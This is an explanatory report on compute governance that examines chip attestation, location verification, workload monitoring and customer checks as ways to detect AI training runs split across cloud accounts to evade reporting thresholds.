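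Attestation replaces the reported number with a cryptographic proof. The chip holds a private key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with measurements of its built-in software and settings. Producing this signature requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check it. A chain of certificates links the chip's certificate to one the verifier already trusts. NVIDIA describes this arrangement for its GB200 switch systems, where only the signing component can access the private key.

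For A and B, this would replace a statistical comparison with an exact one. If one chip signed for both accounts, the verifier would find the same certificate in both. It could check two lists of 10,000 certificates for duplicates, with practically no risk that two different chips would match by chance. Obfuscation would also be much harder than with an unregistered fingerprint. The manufacturer has in effect already enrolled every chip that has a key, so a chip that returned a random signature would fail the check.

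The manufacturer may already have the data needed to compare A and B. NVIDIA runs a remote attestation service that checks GPUs' signed evidence against reference values. According to the service's privacy notice, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and deletes them when it no longer needs them for the service, security or troubleshooting. If A and B had both used the service, NVIDIA could in principle compare their certificates without running anything on the chips.

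Using another company's service would still mean depending on NVIDIA. Intel offers a verifier that checks GPU evidence locally, but it gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A government that did not trust NVIDIA, or the country where it is based, would have the same objection to Intel's verifier as to NVIDIA's own service. Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security challenges facing verification that relies on features inside AI chips.

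Attestation can also produce false alarms. On some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, a repair procedure permanently switches off faulty memory channels. NVIDIA warns that the repair changes the physical measurements that attestation checks, so a working GPU can fail. It says these failures are not a security vulnerability. A verifier would need to distinguish a failed measurement from an invalid signature, because only the signature is evidence of which chip responded.

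### Why confidential computing does not guard against the chip's owner

NVIDIA's attestation keys are part of its confidential computing system, which protects a customer's data from the people who run the server. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the system extends the protection on the host's processor to the GPU, starting with Hopper. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for an encrypted session only after its signed evidence passes verification. This ties the customer's work to a particular attested chip, which a signature alone would not do.

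The system is not designed to withstand physical attacks because its intended customers, such as a bank that rents GPUs, worry mainly about a dishonest administrator or a compromised hypervisor, both of which would attack through software. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all exclude physical attacks from the threats their systems are meant to withstand. In compute governance, however, the suspect may be the chip's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory. Tee and Happel cite NVIDIA's white paper, which excludes advanced physical attacks, and argue that an owner with specialised equipment for inspecting and altering chips could potentially extract the keys.

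An owner with a copied key could give it to a decoy, and the verifier would see a valid signature. But the owner would need a key for each chip it faked. To make 10,000 shared accelerators look like 20,000, it would need keys from 10,000 other genuine chips. If those chips were still in use elsewhere, the same certificates might appear twice. Tee and Happel do not estimate the cost of extracting a key.

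Cheaper physical attacks have already weakened other parts of the system. The article on physical attacks describes TEE.fail, a 2025 attack that takes about three minutes and works on servers with DDR5 memory. Two attacks from the previous month had worked only on servers with the older DDR4. TEE.fail targets the host, not the key inside the GPU. But according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's confidential GPUs require a protected host processor, and the article lists NVIDIA's system among those that the attack makes untrustworthy.

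*Confidential LLM Inference* also found that the H100 does not encrypt its main memory and that the fast links between H100s are unprotected, so GPUs must go through the host to communicate securely. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. This makes it harder to read a customer's data, but an owner with a laboratory might still be able to extract the key.

Baker and colleagues considered what would stop a state determined to conceal a violation. They describe six layers of verification: security features on the chip, taps on the network between chips, sensors that record signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that evaders could get around the first three until research has made substantial progress, and that insecure chips may need replacing.

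### Locating a chip by its response time

The most developed use for chip identity is checking where a chip is. Tee and Happel credit the method to a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

d = c(t − t<sub>0</sub>)/2,

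where c is the speed of light, t the measured time, and t<sub>0</sub> the shortest time in which the chip could have worked out its reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds longer than t<sub>0</sub>, the chip is within 1,500 km. Several servers in different places give overlapping circles, and the chip must be where they overlap. An owner can delay a reply and make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer than it is unless it finds a way to compute the reply in less than t<sub>0</sub>.

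The timing shows only that something within 1,500 km replied. A decoy in a permitted country would pass the timing check while the real chip worked in a forbidden one, so the verifier also needs proof that the reply came from the right chip. At present that proof is a signature made with the chip's key. Tee and Happel propose a fingerprint instead, because the chip's owner might have copied the key.

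A fingerprint that takes 2.9 seconds is a poor way to measure distance, however. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and must travel both ways, so each millisecond that an owner saves lets it move the chip 100 km further away. Running the program 1% faster saves 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km. Running it 5% faster allows 14,500 km, more than a third of the way around the Earth. The verifier could not solve this by using a quick signature for distance and a slow fingerprint for identity, because a decoy with a copied key could answer the quick test itself and forward the slow one to the real chip. A fingerprint for checking location would have to run much faster, or the verifier would have to know its fastest possible run time to within a fraction of a per cent.

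Location helps only a little in determining whether accounts A and B share chips. If A's chips reply within one millisecond to a server in Ohio and B's chips do the same for a server in Ireland, each set is within 150 km of its server, so the accounts cannot be sharing hardware at that moment. If both sets are in the same data centre, the verifier can't tell from location whether they are the same chips.

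### NVIDIA's location software and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA has built software that combines attestation with response times. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the plans made public in December 2025 were for an optional software update that would estimate a chip's location using the GPU's confidential computing functions and the delay to NVIDIA's servers. In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced the general availability of the finished service, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that reports the condition of their GPUs to NVIDIA's cloud. The program can run integrity checks daily, but NVIDIA supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. If A and B rented H200s, the service would not give them signed identities.

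Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States. These companies are to use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when US export control officials audit them. The software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by then, and NVIDIA said it would also continue checking sites in person after delivery, according to Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers*.

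TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that NVIDIA had still not given a date for the requirement or said how audits would establish location. It added that an accelerator's location does not reveal who is using it, since a company can rent chips abroad without importing any.

The US Congress may make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act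 to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It was not yet law on 3 December 2026, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering the measures.

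The bill does not prescribe a technology. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn statements from companies and location signals from the chips as ways to comply. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that location signals would be the cheapest. In March 2026, the US semiconductor industry's trade association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could comply, but NVIDIA put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

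Supporters and critics of the bill agree that software can be fooled. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticises the draft for not specifying how to verify location if someone compromises the protected part of the chip, or what happens to users who fake the signals. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that location checks in software are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they are a cheap deterrent because a smuggler with a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. That argument is strong if each chip has to be attacked separately, as key extraction might require, but much weaker if a single software flaw works on every server.

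For A and B, the Act would help mainly by making signed identities more common. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate proposal, is closer to their situation. It would let the US Commerce Department regulate the renting of controlled chips over the internet, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Officials enforcing it would need to know both where a chip was and which customer was using it.

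### Using keys and fingerprints together

Where a chip has a working key and the verifier trusts its manufacturer, attestation is better evidence that A and B share that chip. Checking a signature gives an exact result without a threshold, and the result does not change when the chip warms up or restarts. Tee and Happel's fingerprint has passed one small test in which no one tried to defeat it, which gives no reason to expect it to withstand an owner who does try.

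The main argument for fingerprints over cryptographic keys is that a leaked key can be copied. An owner who copies a key can use it in any number of decoys, and a verifier cannot detect them from their signatures. The owner cannot copy a chip's manufacturing variation into another chip in the same way, and would have to predict its effects instead. Fingerprinting also needs no secret inside the chip and no special hardware, so a verifier could try it on accelerators that lack usable attestation.

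A noisy fingerprint would be far more useful as a check on keys than as a replacement for them. Suppose an operator presents 10,000 decoys with copied keys. Each signature identifies one registered chip, so the verifier compares each decoy only with that chip's enrolled fingerprint. With a false match rate of 1%, about 100 decoys would pass and 9,900 would fail. If the verifier had only the fingerprints, it would need 100 million comparisons to check all of A against all of B, and the same error rate would produce a million false matches.

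If 5% of genuine measurements failed, a cluster of 10,000 genuine chips would produce about 500 failures, which would still need investigating. But the verifier could tell 9,900 failures from 500 without knowing either error rate precisely. To cheat the combined check, an operator would have to copy the keys and also predict each chip's answers to unfamiliar seeds. The check works only for chips whose fingerprints the authorities recorded before anyone could have copied their keys.

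## From a shared chip to a reportable training run

Suppose the verifier has established, by signature or by fingerprint, that accounts A and B used the same accelerators. Laws on AI set duties for people who train large models, and getting from a shared chip to a large training run takes several more steps. The whole argument runs like this:

1. The verifier can measure the chips in both accounts.
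2. If two measurements match, they came from the same chip.
3. If two accounts used the same chip, one customer, or several customers working together, controlled both.
4. If the customers are linked, the accounts worked on one training run.
5. That run exceeded a reporting threshold.

Each step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. If each of the five steps had a 90% chance of being right given those before it, the conclusion would have a 59% chance of being right. Some steps are much less certain than that. The fingerprinting experiments provide evidence only about measuring and matching. The other steps depend on how clouds allocate hardware, how developers organise their work, and what the law counts toward a reportable training run.

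### Thresholds and customer checks

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) lists the main thresholds governments have adopted. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. California's SB 53 sets transparency and incident-reporting requirements for developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order also required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

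The European and Californian thresholds apply to the computation that goes into a model, whichever accounts paid for it. A developer who splits 10<sup>26</sup> operations across four accounts has done as much training as one who uses a single account, but structuring makes the total harder for anyone else to calculate.

Rules on identifying customers are less settled. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud providers check the identity of any customer whose computing approaches a threshold, as banks check theirs. A provider would ask for proof of incorporation and the names of directors and beneficial owners (anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it). Where relevant, it would also investigate anyone the customer sublets the hardware to.

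In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks on the foreign customers of US providers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these checks to domestic customers who use frontier-scale computing. Without that extension, the checks would not cover an American developer who opened both accounts A and B. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) judged that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with structuring.

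### Choosing which accounts to measure

A verifier outside the cloud has to know which accounts to compare. Egan and Heim expect this to be manageable, because most customers should use either far less computing than the threshold or far more, and anyone who wants thousands of GPUs usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff. But a developer who splits a run is trying to avoid looking like a large customer. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. Someone who split a run just over the threshold equally among four accounts would reach about 25% in each, triggering neither warning.

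When accounts share chips in succession, account A may have closed by the time B looks suspicious, and the verifier can no longer fingerprint the chips A used. The verifier would therefore have to fingerprint the chips of every large account routinely while it was open, including the accounts of customers nobody suspects. The measurements take seconds, so the obstacle is getting either the customer or the operator to agree to run the program.

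Whether a match means the same chip depends on error rates that nobody has measured for data-centre accelerators at this scale, although counting matches across a whole cluster gives much stronger evidence than a single match. We assume here, for the sake of argument, that the matches correctly identify chips and that A and B used the same 10,000 chips.

### Every cluster has a next tenant

If A and B each paid for whole accelerators during the same weeks, the match indicates that the operator sold the same hardware twice. The two customers may not know of each other, and both may be victims.

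If A and B used the chips one after the other, the match is even weaker evidence that they are connected. Every cluster that stays in business has a series of tenants whose fingerprints match, and most of those tenants will be unrelated. Some companies also reassign chips much faster. *Recycling the World Computer*, by Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin, describes how Modal, a computing company, reassigns idle GPUs to other work in a fleet that spans several clouds and regions. A single GPU in such a fleet could serve many unrelated customers in a day.

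The size of the overlap might seem to help. If a provider has M suitable GPUs and assigns them at random, the expected number of chips that B inherits from A is

10,000 × 10,000 / M.

With 40,000 GPUs, that would be 2,500 shared chips between unrelated accounts, so an overlap of 10,000 would look suspicious. But large training jobs need chips with fast links between them, so a provider is more likely to hand over a whole cluster than a random selection. Suppose it has two clusters of 10,000 and an unrelated account is equally likely to get either. Even if an account linked to A would always get A's old cluster, a match is only twice as likely for linked accounts as for unrelated ones. A verifier who thought that one pair of accounts in 100 was linked should raise that estimate to about two in 100.

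A developer continuing a training run has reasons to stay on hardware it has already tested, and it is worth asking why a customer wants one particular cluster when others are free. But the provider's correspondence would show such a request more clearly than a fingerprint would. A developer can also move a training run by saving the model, copying it to another cluster of suitable chips, and resuming there, so linked accounts may share no chips.

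Identity checks are a direct way to find out whether several customers are really one entity. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for noticing this, which they think providers probably do already to stop people getting around their terms of service. The obvious way to evade these checks is to set up shell companies. Rules on beneficial ownership would make that harder, but Egan and Heim expect determined actors to keep trying.

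### One customer, several jobs

Even if one company controls both accounts, it may be using them for different things. Heim and colleagues divide the life of a model into design, training, enhancement (further training on a smaller dataset) and deployment. The company could be training a model in A and answering users' questions in B, or it could be running hundreds of small experiments. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much computing as the training run. If two linked accounts used 10<sup>26</sup> operations between them, the training run might therefore have taken only 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the European threshold but under the Californian one.

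To show that B continued A's run, the verifier could look for a transfer of the model's weights from A to B. Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, so its weights occupy 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Providers already record how much data enters and leaves a cluster. A download of that size from A, followed by a similar upload to B, would suggest a handover but not prove one, because customers also upload large open models for ordinary use. A developer could also make a handover harder to detect by sending the file in pieces over several days.

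The verifier would also want to know whether the chips were training anything. Workload classification addresses this question, and it has made more progress on data-centre accelerators than fingerprinting has. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report about themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It detected only 43% of cases with the hardest disguise, in which a few small training updates are hidden among ordinary use of a model.

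Those readings pass through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200. Using five seconds of electrical current measurements, their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a language model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The four methods they tested for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%.

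In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200's supply current while it ran only the work its operator had declared, then monitored the current for departures from that pattern. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The method also requires that the initial recordings contain only declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of the failure.

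None of this identifies a chip. If accounts A and B both show training, the verifier knows only that both are training models, possibly different ones.

### From chip-hours to operations

Chips and hours still have to become a number of operations. Suppose each GPU manages an effective 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Then 10,000 GPUs do 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> takes

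10<sup>26</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or 289 days.

The answer depends heavily on that assumed speed. Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 H100s for 90 days implies about 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per chip, and at that speed the run would last 540 days. In the other direction, a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak speed. Two customers could therefore be billed the same amount for identical chips and do amounts of training that differ by a factor of two or more, and knowing exactly which chips they used would not reduce that uncertainty.

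Chip-hours are more useful as an upper limit on the compute that could have gone to a forbidden run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips have done. The verifier checks the register, partly by re-running some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, and works out whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this argument non-trivial for most ways of classifying the work. Chip identity matters modestly here, because a chip that appears under two names makes the upper limit too high.

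### Four accounts and 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Now let a developer split the run equally among four accounts. Each does 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a quarter of the Californian threshold, and each needs 10,000 GPUs for about 72 days. What a verifier finds when it compares the accounts' chips depends on how the developer arranges them:

| Arrangement | GPUs in use at once | Total time | Chips that match between two accounts |
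|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, four accounts in turn on the same cluster | 10,000 | 289 days | 10,000 |
| One developer, four accounts in turn at four providers | 10,000 | 289 days | None |
| One developer, four accounts in parallel on different clusters | 40,000 | 72 days | None |
| Four unrelated customers in turn on the same cluster | 10,000 | 289 days | 10,000 |

These figures assume a perfect fingerprint, yet the developer who takes turns on one cluster still looks exactly like four unrelated customers, and the other two ways of splitting the run produce no matches. A verifier who treated matches as the sign of structuring would accuse the unrelated customers and miss the developers who used different hardware.

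The developer also has a commercial reason to avoid the one arrangement that leaves a trace. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting,

T = 1/(g<sub>H</sub> + g<sub>S</sub> + g<sub>I</sub>),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. If progress is fast, a run that starts later on better chips will overtake one that has been going for a long time. At current growth rates, T comes to about 4.5 months. Four accounts in turn would need more than nine months, while four in parallel would finish in less than two and a half.

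That argument is weaker for smaller runs and when developers have more time. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take the same 10,000 GPUs only 29 days, so four accounts could easily stay below the European threshold by taking turns of about a week each. Under a treaty that slowed AI progress, Rahman puts T at about two years, which makes even the 289-day run reasonable. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) allow developers around 18 months. They consider splitting a run into consecutive pieces the simplest form of structuring, because the technical details of the job hardly change.

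### Training one model on separate clusters

To run the four accounts in parallel, developers can use data parallelism to train one model in four places. Each cluster trains a copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the clusters combine their changes at intervals. Combining them after every step requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each copy train for many steps in between, which can cut the traffic by a factor of about 500, according to Kryś and colleagues. Volunteers and companies trained INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, over the internet and combined its copies only once every 38 minutes.

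Large companies already train models across several sites for reasons unrelated to evasion. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, and expect the practice to become more common because individual sites don't have enough electricity. The distances between those sites are not public, but the examples suggest that the 40,000-GPU arrangement is more than a theoretical concern.

Rahman examined a much harder version, in which the evader has at most the equivalent of 16 H100s at each site, to stay below the size at which a 2025 treaty proposal would make owners register a cluster. The sites are connected at 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. In his simulation, 34 such sites with $31 million of hardware can reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations within two years. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

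The second figure is less alarming than it looks because each site has so little memory that the evader has to train a model too small for the amount of computation. The result would be about as good as a well-proportioned model trained on one cluster with 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The figure is also extrapolated far beyond the largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Rahman says that the precise values are very uncertain above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

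Four clusters of 10,000 GPUs would lose far less efficiency. In Rahman's model, the biggest loss usually comes from averaging many copies, and here there are only four. Letting copies train for 50 steps between exchanges reduces efficiency by about 9% for a model with 250 billion parameters. If that were the only loss, the run would take 80 days instead of 72.

No chip appears twice in any of these runs, so the verifier needs another way to detect them. Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would work, because his simulated sites need less than 40 megabits per second to pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than an average American household connection, and could send their data at irregular times. He has more confidence in chip registers, whistleblower programmes, ordinary intelligence work, and limits on how much memory and computing power anyone can own without registering it.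 Fingerprints could support a chip register, and would then help against parallel structuring by tracking all the chips rather than by matching accounts.

### What cooperative providers could find

Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting structuring is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They consider developers who split a run over time, split it among simultaneous accounts, or disguise training as other work. Their method first classifies each job, then looks for connections across jobs and providers.

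The conclusion assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. It also assumes that these providers can record each job's computing, network traffic and memory use without reading the customer's data, can identify their customers, and may report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Finally, it assumes that developers want their model within a reasonable time, so a detection method succeeds if it forces an evader to take three years or more. None of these assumptions concerns chip identity, because a provider that knows who its customers are and how much they have trained can add up each customer's training across accounts, whichever chips they used.

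The assumption about the number of providers looks doubtful. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) was tracking 209 companies that rent out GPUs by November 2025. Most of them may be too small for a frontier training run, but a developer who splits the run 20 ways needs only providers that can each handle a twentieth of it. Seferis and Fist say the precise number is not significant. That may be right for the arithmetic, but in practice every additional provider is another company that has to keep honest records and send them to the same place.

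Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may limit what competing providers can share from those customer records. They suggest official guidance or legislation, and mention private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. A's provider and B's provider could use it to find out whether they have the same beneficial owner on file.

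The history of US bank reporting shows the risk of relying on a reporting rule alone. Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by splitting their deposits, a practice called "structuring". Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the rule between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

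### Who would need the method

A regulator who trusts the provider and can obtain its records has little use for fingerprints, except perhaps as an occasional audit. Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for customers to falsify the technical records used for billing.

The case for fingerprinting is stronger when the operator is the suspect. Scher and Thiergart imagine an agreement between governments in which a state runs the data centres and has the resources to deceive inspectors. But such an operator also controls everything between the verifier's program and the chip, so fingerprinting is easiest to defeat where it is most valuable. In Scher and Thiergart's main alternative, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors who can enter the building can settle whether it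 contains 10,000 accelerators or 20,000. Fingerprints would matter between visits, or where the operator allows only remote checks.

Resale could cause the same compute to be counted twice, even if every company reports honestly. Suppose a provider rents 10,000 GPUs to a reseller for 90 days, and the reseller rents all of them to account B. At the effective speed used above, the chips can do 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the provider and the reseller each report their own customer and a regulator adds the reports together, the total is 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Modal's multi-cloud fleet suggests that the same GPU could easily appear in two companies' records.

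A fingerprint could reveal the double count, but so could the reseller's contract with the provider. Egan and Heim propose checks on subletting partly for this reason. Fingerprints become useful if the reseller hides where its capacity comes from. Egan and Heim suggest that enforcers might search for undisclosed resale of large amounts of computing, including on the dark web. The verifier could rent some of the capacity on offer, fingerprint the chips, and compare the results with a register or with chips it had measured at known providers. A match would trace the hardware to its source even if the seller refused to produce a contract or invoice. It would not reveal what earlier buyers had used the chips for.

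On an open marketplace, where many owners list GPUs for rent by the hour, an owner might advertise one GPU as four. Each renter would get a working chip and might notice nothing as long as the other renters' jobs were idle. A renter who suspected this could rent all four listings at once and run a heavy job on each. If the listings shared one chip, the jobs would slow down together, and the renter could demand a refund without identifying the chip. Fingerprints would help if the owner used a scheduler that hid the slowdown, or if the renter could test only one listing at a time.

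Some networks have instead removed the incentive to list fake GPUs. Kryś and colleagues describe decentralised training projects that accept GPUs from strangers and check cryptographic proofs of the work each GPU has done. If the network pays only for work that passes the check, an owner gains nothing by listing a GPU four times. Fake listings also matter little to regulators unless there are very many of them, since a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations occupies 10,000 GPUs for about a month. They would make a marketplace look capable of more training than it is, so a regulator who believed them would overestimate the risk.

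### The conflict with tenants' security

An attacker looking for a target's host can make any measurement that a verifier can make from inside a rented machine. Providers have already blocked some of these measurements to protect their customers.

Heim and colleagues count isolation between customers among a provider's basic responsibilities. They think current protections are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers, and they want stricter security standards for providers that can host frontier training. A government that followed this advice while relying on timing channels for verification would be asking providers to close channels it needs them to keep open.

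The conflict is sharper for some measurements than for others. Few customers need to know when their host last started, so a provider can hide this without disrupting many of them. The race between a GPU's processing units uses ordinary instructions that many programs depend on, and a provider could not block them without breaking its customers' software. Fingerprints of the accelerator may therefore stay available for longer than fingerprints of the host. They are probably also less dangerous, because a customer who rents whole servers does not share them with other customers who might attack it. The remaining harm is a loss of privacy. A company that rented the same cluster twice, and measured it both times, could tell that it had the same chips, and companies that pooled their measurements could work out which of them had rented the same chips and in what order.

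A provider could instead close the channels to tenants and open a special interface for the verifier. That would protect tenants, but the measurements would then come through software written by the provider. A verifier who trusted that software could just as well ask the provider for its placement records.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes its measurements outside the computer, which bypasses the operator's software but could expose confidential information. They cite work in which attackers used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and research that reconstructed users' text from the way a language model routed it internally. A developer asked to accept a permanent current probe on every accelerator would want to know who else could read its measurements.
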